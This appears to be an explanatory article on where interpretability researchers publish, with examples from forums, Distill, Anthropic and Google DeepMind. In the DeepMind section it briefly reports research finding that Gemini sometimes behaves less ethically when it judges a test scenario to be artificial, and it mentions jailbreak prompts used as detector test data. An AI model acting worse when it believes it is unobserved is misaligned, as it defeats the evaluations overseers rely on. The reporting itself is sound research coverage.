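# Choosing where to publish interpretability results: forum posts, lab web threads, arXiv and conferences

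## What a publication venue does for an interpretability result

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Most of it now concerns large language models, which take in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. Engineers decide how such a network trains, but nobody writes the procedure it ends up using, so researchers have to work that out afterwards from the network's weights and internal activity.

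Researchers can publish an interpretability result as a forum post, an article on a laboratory's own website, an arXiv preprint, a workshop paper or a full conference paper. These routes differ in speed, cost, checking, career credit and readership. How much each difference matters depends a good deal on the kind of result.

### What the results look like

Definitions of mechanistic interpretability vary in strictness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey, requires a mechanistic analysis to examine the network's internals, not only its inputs and outputs, and to support a causal claim, normally by changing something inside the network and observing the effect. Everyday usage is looser. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) counts four meanings of the word, one of which covers any work by members of a particular community, whatever their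 methods. That meaning is relevant to the choice of venue because the community had its own places to publish.

The induction head is the standard example of a finding. Given the text "ABABA", with each letter as one token, a language model will tend to continue with "B". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads, which are components that move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, produce this behaviour. The first head copies into each position the identity of the token just before it, so every B is marked as preceded by A. The second head, in a later layer, operates at the final A. It finds the earlier tokens marked as preceded by A, which are Bs, and raises the probability that B comes next. The same two heads work on other tokens too, so after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they raise the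 probability of "sat".

Two heads working together like this form a circuit, a set of connected components in a network that together carry out an identifiable task. Most people probably picture a proposed circuit when they think of an interpretability result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of finding one into three steps: split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, then test the hypothesis. Authors can stop and publish at any step, which is one reason results in this field vary so much in maturity. Even a well-tested circuit may be only a partial explanation. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that induction heads would not count as a full explanation under the strictest current definition, because it would still need to be shown how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating two-token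 pattern.

A second kind of result is a method. Researchers need a way to detect induction heads to study them in many models, and the early test, based on the mathematics of the weights, became unwieldy in large ones. Olsson and colleagues switched to a behavioural definition. They fed models a random string of tokens twice and looked for heads that attend to whatever followed the current token the first time. The string is random so that a head cannot get it right by knowing common phrases. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) turned the same idea into a score between 0 and 1, averaged over 1,000 random sequences. Another widely used method is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to split a model's internal activity into many rarely active, more readable parts.

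Most negative results are hard to interpret. When a technique fails, readers have to decide whether the idea was wrong or the attempt was poor. The finding that models with a single layer have no induction heads is easier to interpret because it comes with an explanation. An induction head depends on the output of a head in an earlier layer, and a single-layer model has no earlier layer.

A replication repeats an earlier test, often on other models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers set the output of every induction head to zero in three language models and had them predict artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen heads made little difference.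 This control is important because damage to any part of a network might have hurt its performance. The task was new, so this is a loose replication, which can be more informative than an exact one.

The last kind is the preliminary observation, and the induction heads article again provides an example. Besides the two-head circuit, Olsson and colleagues offered "preliminary and indirect evidence" for a much bigger claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning (the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text) in large models. They trained 34 models and switched off heads more than 50,000 times. In-context learning appeared abruptly, in a window of roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed in the same window. They rated their evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for the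 claim about most in-context learning in large models. They published the weaker evidence partly because they wanted reporting of inconclusive evidence to become normal. Anthropic's interpretability team shared even slighter observations in *Circuits Updates* (2026), telling readers to treat the contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting and saying it would probably never write papers about some of them.

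So a single article contained a circuit, a detection test, a negative result and a tentative general claim, and each benefits from different things in a venue. Anyone with access to a model can rerun the detection test, but to judge the claim about large models, readers have to think hard about what else might have changed during the same period of training.

### Five jobs

Librarians and computer scientists have a useful list of what publication is for. Van de Sompel, Payette and colleagues (2004), in *Rethinking Scholarly Communication*, took it from earlier work by Roosendaal and Geurts. In plain words, a venue can

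- fix a date of priority, so that others can see who had the finding first (registration);
- check the work (certification);
- spread it to people who might use it (awareness);
- keep it findable and citable years later (archiving);
- give the author credit that counts towards jobs, grants or promotion (rewarding).

A traditional journal did nearly all of this itself. It recorded when the manuscript arrived, ran the peer review (assessment by other researchers, chosen by the venue, that decides whether it accepts a paper), printed the article and gave it prestige. Libraries kept the copies. Van de Sompel and colleagues' main point was that separate services can do these jobs when research is shared over a network. Physicists were already registering results on arXiv and having journals certify them later.

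The induction heads work also got its priority date, academic reference and checking from separate sources. Anthropic established priority by putting the article on its website on 8 March 2022. Olsson and colleagues added an arXiv copy in September, which gave the work a standard academic reference. By 2024, ICML, one of the large machine learning conferences, had accepted *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* to its main track. That paper treated the evidence for induction heads as robust and asked why a model develops several of them and why they appear so suddenly. When later researchers use a finding in this way, they also check it, though the process is slow and nobody organises it.

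People most often draw a hard line between venues over how work is checked, and that line is partly a convention. In their survey, Barez and colleagues colour citations to peer-reviewed papers and books orange and all others green. Workshop papers are green, like blog posts, even though workshops usually send papers to reviewers. Barez and colleagues warn that green does not mean unreliable, since some of that work went through substantial review inside a leading organisation. Readers can't see such a review, though, so they have to take it on trust.

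Archiving a result involves making it academically legible as well as storing it. Academic legibility is how easily researchers outside the author's circle can find, understand, assess and cite a piece of work. A forum post can stay online for decades and still be hard for a linguist in another country to find, follow or cite. Format and vocabulary affect legibility as much as the venue does.

The credit a researcher gets for a result depends on who is evaluating them. In 2004, Van de Sompel and colleagues knew of no formal reward for posting to arXiv. University committees still mostly count accepted papers, but someone hiring for an interpretability team may judge the work by reading a forum post about it.

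### The five routes

A forum post is an article on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites with many readers who work on AI safety. Readers can vote and comment on a post as soon as it appears. A lab web thread is a series of articles on a laboratory's own website. The best known is Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which includes both full-length studies and short updates. A preprint is a paper that its authors make public, usually on arXiv, without waiting for peer review.

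The other two routes are conference workshops and main conference tracks. A workshop paper is usually short and is presented at a one-day specialist meeting held alongside a larger conference. Many workshops are non-archival, which means that acceptance does not count as formal publication and authors may still submit the paper to a conference. A main-track paper is a full paper published in the proceedings of a conference such as NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR or ACL.

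| Route | Date of priority | Checking | Spread | Findable and citable | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Yes, on posting | Only by readers, afterwards | Forum readers, quickly | Stable link, but weak coverage in academic indexes | Informal |
| Lab web thread | Yes, on a date the lab records | Inside the lab, if it chooses | Wide when the lab is well known | For as long as the lab keeps the site up | Informal, tied to the lab's name |
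| arXiv preprint | Yes, with an independent date stamp | Light screening, no verdict on the claims | Alerts and search engines | Yes, with a permanent identifier | Little formal credit by itself |
| Workshop paper | Yes, unless a preprint came first | Usually a light peer review | Specialists at the meeting | Varies; often no proceedings | Some |
| Main-track paper | Yes, but late; a preprint has often fixed it already | Full peer review | Conference and academic readers | Yes, in the proceedings | The most formal credit |

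No venue in the table does everything well, but an author can usually use several. Several of the entries are also less precise than the table makes them look, especially "full peer review".

### Why the choice is so open here

Interpretability researchers often publish outside academic venues, largely because the habit took hold early in the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers. The series ran from March 2020 to April 2021 in Distill, an online journal that has since stopped publishing. Some of those researchers moved to Anthropic and continued the work in the company's own web thread. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023 most work under the label circulated on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and rarely reached arXiv or an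 academic venue. Some people in AI safety argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. The NLP interpretability community grew up separately. Its members are academics who have studied the internals of language models since about 2016, mainly at ACL conferences and the BlackboxNLP workshop. The institutional divide is narrower now. Sharkey and colleagues' review, for example, has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and several non-profits and universities. Publishing outside academic venues is still not unusual, though.

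Some interpretability research needs little funding. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses synthetic data to train a model with two attention layers and one head in each, which is about as small as a model can be and still contain an induction head. One person without a grant can do work on that scale, and the result can be a finding that is real but too slight for a conference paper. Other projects need far more resources. Training 34 models takes a company or a well-funded group, and Barez and colleagues stress that detailed mechanistic analysis takes researchers' time as well as computing power.

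Interpretability evidence also fits badly into a conventional paper. It often consists of attention patterns, annotated examples, or circuit diagrams that readers would like to click through. Van de Sompel and colleagues complained in 2004 that publications treated anything other than text as an add-on, and this is still true of conference PDFs with page limits. Web pages can make this material central and interactive. Neuronpedia, which publishes *The Residual Stream*, a blog on interpretability tools, lets readers trace circuits and steer models, and its developers were still adding to the tools in October 2026.

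The formats that display qualitative evidence best don't require outside review before publication. This is a drawback because researchers can easily choose such evidence selectively, even without intending to mislead. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers often validate interpretability methods by whether the output looks plausible rather than by rigorous testing.

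## Posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Anyone can open a LessWrong account, write up a result and submit it the same day. LessWrong started in 2009 as a community blog about rationality. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was an early advocate of AI safety research, and many of his readers took up the subject. The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a narrower site for established AI safety researchers. The two sites share a database and user accounts, and everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong.

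### From draft to readers

According to LessWrong's FAQ, moderators check a new user's first post or comment and may reject it. After that, posts normally go live without review. Moderators sort posts into "Frontpage" posts, which visitors see by default, and personal blogposts, which readers have to look for. Frontpage posts must be relevant to the site's main interests, likely to stay relevant, and written to explain rather than persuade. A technical result about a language model should qualify easily.

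The Alignment Forum is much harder to join than LessWrong. Its 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, which was still live in November 2026, puts the membership at about 50 to 100 people. Members can post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. Doing alignment research for a living is not enough to qualify for membership. Non-members can submit work under the procedure in *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members*. The post appears on LessWrong immediately, and the Forum decides within three days whether to accept it, giving at least one sentence of explanation if it declines.

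Membership has caused some resentment. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), a researcher who had co-written summaries of 70 interpretability papers complained about being refused membership after a long and opaque process. An administrator replied that the team accepted almost no applications and preferred to invite people. The summaries had already appeared on the Forum before the refusal, so for most authors membership is mainly a matter of status and convenience.

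By March 2026, LessWrong also required authors to put language-model output in a labelled block that names the model. This includes model-written text that a person edited and human text that a model substantially revised. The rule exempts light edits by a model, code, and facts or arguments that the author found with a model's help but put in their own words. An automated detector scores each post, and the site rejects any that score above a threshold. Moderators announced that they would lower the threshold and apply the check to established users as well as new ones. A new user's post will probably not be approved if it consists mostly of labelled blocks.

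The moderators reason that a post is testimony, so "I didn't write that sentence" is a bad answer when a reader asks why the author is so confident about a claim. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that he often dictates a rough draft, has a model turn it into prose in his own style, and then edits it. As he read the rule, he would have to label several of his most popular posts, and readers would skip them as "slop". The moderators answered that tidying up dictation was a different case and that none of his examples would have triggered the detector. They put the limit somewhere between changing scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. In practice, someone with an interpretability result can let a model write all the code but should write the prose themselves, or at least dictate it.

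A post's votes and age determine how long it stays near the top of the home page. Points from votes are called karma, and authors accumulate it from everything they write. Users with more karma have stronger votes. According to a help page by jimrandomh and other contributors, an ordinary vote is worth one or two points, while a "strong vote" is worth 1 point from a newcomer, 9 from a user with 10,000 karma and 16 from a user with 500,000. The Alignment Forum has a separate score, which only people with voting rights there can change.

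Moderators also "curate" about three posts a week and email them to subscribers. In January 2025 the list had more than 30,000 addresses, and typically over half the recipients opened the email. That is at least 15,000 opens per curated post, though opening the email doesn't mean reading the post. A podcast includes narrations of every curated post and every post with at least 125 karma.

Authors can revise a post in response to readers' comments. Comments have a second set of buttons for agreement and disagreement, so a reader can mark a criticism as worth seeing without endorsing it. Authors with more than 50 karma can delete comments on their personal blogposts without leaving a trace in the thread, and those with more than 2,000 can do the same on their Frontpage posts. A lack of critical comments is therefore weak evidence that readers had no criticisms.

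### What Google DeepMind put in posts

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also publishes papers, so its forum updates give a good idea of what a paper leaves out. Nanda (2024) said in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* that Anthropic's monthly updates had inspired the format. The update contained early steps in larger projects, small investigations, replications and negative results, none of which yet met the team's bar for a paper. In one item of the full post, Arthur Conmy and Nanda used a sparse autoencoder to take apart steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its output towards a theme. They found a single feature that improved on the existing anger vector, but they could only partly interpret the wedding vector.

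The second update, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), had far more consequences. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders, which they and much of the field had put a lot of work into, were useful for a practical task: detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt. They compared two kinds of detector on the 9-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2. One was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the raw activity in one layer of the model. The other could use only one or a few of the autoencoder's features.

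They expected the feature-based detector to work better on unfamiliar prompts, since a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features should be less able to learn accidental patterns. To test this, they trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets. Some test prompts contained jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals) that were absent from the training set.

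The linear probe's AUROC (the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one) was 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A detector using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, the reverse of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity. Their AUROC was lower than that of probes trained on the raw activity, by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder was probably discarding information that the task needed.

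The autoencoder did help reveal a flaw in the datasets. One of its best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other giveaways before the final comparison. This also improved the linear probe, and they acknowledged that it biased the comparison somewhat against autoencoders.

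The team described the update as a set of snippets that they "didn't consider a good fit for turning into a paper". They could not tell why the autoencoders had failed, and offered several explanations. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The autoencoder might have learned the right concepts badly, or missed some of them. Or it might have represented the accidental patterns as well as the real ones, in which case nothing would have made the detector rely on the real ones instead. A conference reviewer could fairly ask the team to find out which explanation was right, but the team was about to move most of its effort elsewhere, partly because other groups had found similar failures in probing, unlearning and steering. A post was therefore probably the only way most of this material would be published.

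Much of it is practical advice. Smith and colleagues tried several ways of adapting autoencoders to chat, including resetting some of the features and adding the probe's own training prompts, and found little difference between them. They recommended the option that needed the least compute, which was training an existing autoencoder a little more on chat data. They also found that a probe works about as well when applied at the marker that ends the user's turn as when it takes the highest reading from the whole prompt. Results like these save other people weeks of work, but would get at most a line in a paper's appendix. A drawback of the informality is that the published text still has two "TODO" notes in place of cross-references.

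The team also gave its opinion that the field had probably over-invested in sparse autoencoders, and this drew the best comments. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that rough, partial understanding of a model could already be useful, for example to remove a known bias from a classifier without labelled data about the bias. He accepted that people who had hoped for a complete account of a model's computations had more reason to change their minds. In one of the more specific comments, a reader questioned whether a new training penalty in the update had a principled basis. A member of the team answered that they would have checked it further if they were continuing the work, but "thought it better to release it than not".

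The negative results left the question open. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) cited "a growing number of negative results" as their reason for testing whether the method beats random baselines. Google DeepMind's team still uses the same format but now covers a wider range of subjects. Its *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* opened a new series in June 2026 with the finding that Gemini sometimes behaves less ethically when it reasons that a test scenario is artificial, often because it treats the scenario as a puzzle to beat. The researchers had only correlational evidence and said their main purpose was to document that the effect exists.

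### Posts that later work builds on

A forum post can become a standard reference. A good example in interpretability is *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), the pseudonymous post that introduced the logit lens. A language model turns its internal state into a prediction only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion after each earlier layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there and how the prediction changes from layer to layer.

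The post came with a notebook in which readers could try this themselves. After publication, two commenters suggested comparing the intermediate states with the model's inputs as well as its outputs. nostalgebraist added a section on this, credited them by username, and noted that it arguably cleared up some of the confusion at the end of the original. An edit in May 2021 linked to a new notebook that applied the method to models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

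*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) cites the logit lens post in standard academic form, as "nostalgebraist, 2020", and builds directly on it. The paper also corrects the post, reporting that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where the method seems to work, its output is hard to read because a model may represent the same feature differently from layer to layer. A teaching chapter from the Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group, presents the logit lens as the first attempt of its kind and attributes it to "an anonymous blog post".

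*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) is a more conventional piece of research. It studies how a small model fills in a function's documentation, where each line has to name the function's next argument. Heimersheim and Janiak made the task harder so that the model could not succeed just by counting lines, and it then chose the right name 56% of the time. A circuit of eight attention heads managed 42% with every other head disrupted, against 17% for chance. Adding three more heads raised this to 58%, slightly above the full model. They opened the post by stating how sure they were. They believed they had most of the core mechanism, but their circuit recovered only part of the performance and they had left "a bunch of leads" unexplored. They listed the leads and invited collaborators.

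Some of what is known about this circuit is only in the comments. A reader asked why a four-layer model could do the task and a three-layer one couldn't, when the circuit seemed to need only three layers. Nanda, who had trained the models, thought the smaller one might have had too little data or capacity. One author added that they had since tested three-layer models with an extra type of component, and those models could do the task. Another reply included a warning that swapping one apparently equivalent word for another had misled the researchers during the experiments.

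Other researchers have since built the circuit into software. *Docstring official*, a documentation page for a code library, lists the circuit's heads so that users can replicate the original measurements. Its developer calls the post "the paper" at one point. Heimersheim and Janiak did not specify some token positions, which a careful reviewer might have asked for. In those cases, the developer included every position across a long stretch of the prompt.

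### Weaknesses and the defenders' replies

Feedback on posts is very uneven. The index page for Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates* lists karma and comment counts for the series as of June 2026. The table omits a job advertisement.

| Post | Published | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Update #1, summary | 2024 | 73 | 0 |
| Progress Update #1, full post | 2024 | 80 | 10 |
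| Negative Results for SAEs | 2025 | 117 | 15 |
| A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability | 2025 | 139 | 39 |
| How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well? | 2025 | 68 | 1 |
| Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware | June 2026 | 87 | 7 |
| Building and evaluating model diffing agents | June 2026 | 61 | 2 |
| SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties | June 2026 | 69 | 3 |
| Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail? | June 2026 | 50 | 7 |
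| Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits | June 2026 | 57 | 1 |

The June posts were at most ten days old, so their counts may have risen since. The team is famous, but most of its experimental posts got only a few comments, while one essay about the direction of the field drew almost half of the total. On Janiak's profile, the docstring post has 96 karma and eight comments, but four of the five other posts have no comments. One of those four follows up an open question from the docstring post, about an attention head that does different jobs in different contexts.

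Comments also vary in quality. Under the negative results update, one reader argued that the test was unfair because an autoencoder's reconstruction always loses some information, which gives a probe on the raw activity an advantage. The reader suggested predicting the model's own future behaviour instead. The objection was good, but nobody from the team replied. Nearby comments promoted the commenters' own projects.

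Defenders of the forums think this is still better than the alternative. A commenter on *Publish or perish*, who had recently moved from neuroscience to LessWrong, called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown" and pointed out that experts discuss journal articles in private, where nobody else can learn from them. That description fits the exchange with Marks. But public discussion doesn't help an author whose post gets no comments, whereas a conference assigns someone to read each submission. None of this shows whether comments catch errors as reliably as reviewers do.

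Votes may reward familiar names or popular views. The 117 points on the negative results update could come from ordinary votes by 117 newcomers, or from strong votes by 13 people with 10,000 karma each. The Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, also weights votes by karma, and *Revisiting the karma system* argued there that this feeds groupthink by letting a fairly small number of people decide what everyone sees. Its author had written fewer than a dozen full posts and already had a strong vote worth five points. A reply in *Vote power should scale with karma* defended weighting as part of keeping moderation sustainable, and added that posts with negative scores usually deserve them.

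The DeepMind update is some evidence against the worry that forum votes favour popular views. It criticised a method that many readers worked on, yet it scored well, and the moderator who curated it praised the team for reporting negative results. It doesn't show whether votes also favour well-known authors, because the team was already well known. A similar post by an unknown author would be a better test of that.

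Scholarly search engines cover forum posts poorly, though the evidence for this is indirect. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum is titled *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts*, which suggests that others are not listed. A researcher who searches only academic indexes could easily miss a post like Heimersheim and Janiak's on the docstring circuit. The Alignment Forum's founders hoped that it would become "the archive and library of the field", and the sites do track links between their own posts. The docstring post, for example, has a list of ten later posts that refer to it. But this list leaves out papers and software, so it undercounts the influence of posts that reach people outside the forums. Authors who want a proper academic record can also put a version on arXiv.

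Vocabulary is probably the hardest of these problems to fix, because forum members value their shared language. LessWrong's FAQ credits the site's progress to a large stock of common background ideas, and warns newcomers that they may get downvotes for "ignoring expected knowledge". The Alignment Forum is likewise meant to be a place where people with the same technical background can talk without starting from scratch each time. This saves insiders a lot of explanation, but a linguist who opens the negative results update has to work out "auto-interp", "crosscoders" and "L0" largely unaided. The Forum's FAQ offers newcomers a reading list, but one commenter there complained that it was badly out of date and had nothing on interpretability.

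## Articles on a laboratory's own website

Interpretability's best-known web thread grew out of Distill, the online journal that published the first Circuits articles. Distill ran from 2016 to 2021 and specialised in clear explanations of machine learning, often with interactive diagrams. Its editors wanted academic respect for work that didn't fit in a PDF, so they ran it like a journal, with peer review, permanent identifiers and entries in Google Scholar. The editors warned authors that an article often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate. An editor's first assessment took one to four weeks, and peer review took another one to three months. The journal published the reviews with each article, and readers could raise new problems afterwards.

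The Circuits thread was a looser format within the journal Distill. Its authors wanted to go through InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with about 10,000 neurons, one neuron at a time. They thought the natural unit of publication was a short paper on a single circuit or a small family of features, a narrower topic than is usual in machine learning. Distill published these papers as a series, with critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields. Anyone could suggest an article in an open Slack channel. Previous authors decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements. The editors told readers to treat the series as early exploratory research and admitted that the format might be terrible.

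### Why Distill stopped

In July 2021 the editors of Distill announced a one-year break, which later became indefinite. Chris Olah and three colleagues drafted the explanation (Distill, 2021), much of which concerns the volunteers' workload. For some early articles, editors had spent more than 50 hours helping with diagrams, writing and structure, on top of their jobs. Several burned out. Their help also tended to come too late, because authors had settled an article's foundations before submitting it.

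Distill's editors both mentored authors and judged their articles, and these roles conflicted. An editor who had championed an author for weeks might then have to reject the article. Sometimes the editor had contributed enough to deserve co-authorship, which created a conflict of interest. Critics also complained that Distill published too many articles by its own editors, so the editors held back some of their own articles that they thought readers would value.

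They had also lost faith in their reason for being a journal, which was to let researchers earn ordinary academic credit for interactive articles. After four years they concluded that journal status made little difference, because open-minded institutions took good web articles seriously wherever they appeared, and conservative ones weren't swayed by the label. This was their impression, not the result of a survey, but few people were better placed to judge.

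The editors recommended self-publication for most articles. It is fast, allows any format and doesn't require a paper to fit a journal's scope. Their best argument was that journal review gives little control to authors, who have the most at stake, and gives overworked reviewers no reason to hurry. Authors who ask colleagues for comments can organise the process themselves, and the colleagues are trying to help someone they know. For teams from several institutions, the editors suggested a standalone website, so that the work would not seem to belong to just one institution.

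Distill's editors acknowledged that journal review has benefits. It can filter out false or irreproducible results and papers that aren't worth reading, and make rival groups engage with each other's criticism. It can also give junior researchers feedback they might not get elsewhere, and anonymity may make it fairer. But the editors doubted that journals did these things efficiently. They wanted reviewers to concentrate on important or controversial papers, because they had seen people put far more effort into Distill's public discussion articles than into routine reviews. However, informal review works best for people who already know good reviewers, as the editors did, and a newcomer may have nobody to ask.

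### How Anthropic's thread works

Anthropic started the *Transformer Circuits Thread* in December 2021, five months after Distill closed. It gives the closure as its reason for self-publishing and cites the example of David Ha, who had published articles on standalone sites using Distill's template. Like Ha's articles, Anthropic's thread has its own site, but it presents the company's research, whereas Distill's thread was open to suggestions from anyone.

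The home page separates full papers from less finished work. Anthropic labels some articles "preliminary note" or "informal note", so readers can see how finished the authors think a result is before they read it. It groups smaller items into *Circuits Updates*, the series it asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. Anthropic had published 19 updates by early July 2026 on a loose schedule, with eight in 2024, seven in 2025 and only two in the first half of 2026.

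Anthropic's June 2026 update is a typical small result. A sparse autoencoder normally processes one token at a time, so even a short conversation can produce thousands of readings. Der, Kamath and Thompson instead averaged the model's activations over a whole turn of conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. In one example, the assistant wrongly says that the highest number below 100 without a 9 is 95. The ordinary autoencoder's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the new one had a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles.

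Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the two methods, and preferred the new features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn from a set of ten, it was right 74% of the time with the new features and 95% with the ordinary ones. The update names an internal editor and links to a longer paper. The experiment used Qwen-2.5-7B, which anyone can download, so outsiders could repeat it.

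A full paper takes much more work. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied which concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 the model is ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, refines the logit lens, which reads an intermediate layer as though it were the last one. The J-lens first corrects for what the later layers do. They found the correction by calculating how a tiny change in one layer's activity would alter the final layer, at the same position in the text and at every later position. They averaged this over many positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer. Multiplying a layer's activity by its matrix, then applying the model's usual conversion to words, produces a ranked list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

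Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the J-lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French and named the franc, instead of the peseta, as the pre-euro currency. But it still continued the passage in Spanish. They concluded that the model uses a small set of representations to report and reason, while much automatic processing happens outside them. They compared this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information consciously accessible in the brain.

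The article includes a copy of the interactive viewer the authors used in their research. Its example prompt asks Claude to count to five and introspect deeply. Readers can hover over a table with a cell for every layer and position, or select a word and follow its rank through the model. "Halfway" and "done" appear during the count, although neither word is in the prompt or the answer. A printed figure of the same example would let readers see only the parts the authors highlighted. Readers of the article are still limited to prompts the authors chose, so the examples may not be typical.

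Anthropic also decides whether each result is safe to release. In early 2023 it said that it treats no research area as automatically safe, and that it weighs each release's expected benefit for safety against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities. Difficult cases go to a formal review for information hazards, meaning knowledge that could do harm if it spread. The company declined to discuss in detail what it considers safe to publish because it thought that would be irresponsible. Readers therefore can't tell what it has held back, or whether a detail is missing because it was a safety risk, a trade secret or something nobody had time to write up.

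### Reviewers chosen by the laboratory

The thread has published outside comments for years. Anthropic explained in 2023 that some came from people who had reviewed drafts and others arrived long after publication. For the workspace paper, Anthropic invited three sets of comments and released them with the article. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains comments from the two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, four researchers on AI consciousness, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

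Some of this worked like good peer review. Dehaene and Naccache had several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers in May and June 2026, and the paper changed partly in response. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had demonstrated "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way that information enters the workspace in human brains. They later added a note about a new analysis, in which early layers represented an ambiguous input as ambiguous and later layers quickly settled on one reading. They had also thought 25 simultaneous concepts was a lot for a workspace, but in a further analysis, these amounted to roughly six coherent ideas.

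Anthropic chose all the commentators, and none of them could reject the paper. Dehaene and Naccache, who called the finding a landmark, have an interest in a result that supports their theory. Nanda had previously developed a method with members of Anthropic's team. Such connections are hard to avoid in a small field. In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability, 17 of them on its own team.

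The comments were favourable overall but included some criticism. Nanda called the paper "fantastic" and accepted that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, which the J-lens can partly read. He took no strong position on the comparison with a global workspace, and suspected that some of the more detailed claims would not hold for other models. He expected the lens to be good at suggesting explanations for a model's behaviour, but to produce many false positives.

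Erik Hoel, a consciousness researcher whom Anthropic had not invited to review the paper, was harsher. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he argued that the method made the main conclusion close to inevitable. The J-lens selects activity by its tendency to affect what the model says, so he found it unsurprising that the selected activity is useful for reporting and reasoning. The currency experiment partly answers this objection, because a direction that makes the model more likely to say "French" need not make it answer "franc". Hoel's complaint about the format is harder to answer. He thought the paper would probably never go through peer review and was too big for a commentator to deal with fully in a reasonable time.

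### Testing the results on open models

Outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights, so they usually test the thread's results by looking for the same effects in models they can download. Anthropic gave Nanda an advance draft of the workspace paper, and he and two junior researchers built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 short prompts. Their results were mixed, and Dehaene and colleagues include them in the commentary.

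| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the concept that the model will report | Weak but positive effect |
| Dividing the layers into distinct bands | Somewhat similar, but less clean |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Multilingual and typo tasks | Replicated |
| Recalling facts in several steps | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
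| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed to replicate |

Nanda had found arithmetic one of the most convincing results in the original. He thought his team might have made a mistake, or that Qwen might not be capable enough. Most outside tests of closed-model results have the same uncertainty, because a failure could also mean that the original was wrong or that the effect is specific to Claude. His team did find something new. When Qwen read ambiguous sentences, the lens's output included Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean", and suppressing them made the model worse at recognising puns and rhymes.

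The sharp division into bands of layers looks like one of the paper's weaker claims. Hoel cited an analysis of several open models, by someone at the AI company Prime Intellect, that found no sharp three-part structure. He warned that the analysis was early and not an exact replication, and complained that Anthropic had not released enough detail for one. Gurnee and colleagues themselves noted that the transition was more gradual in some models, and that examining only some of the layers had exaggerated its sharpness.

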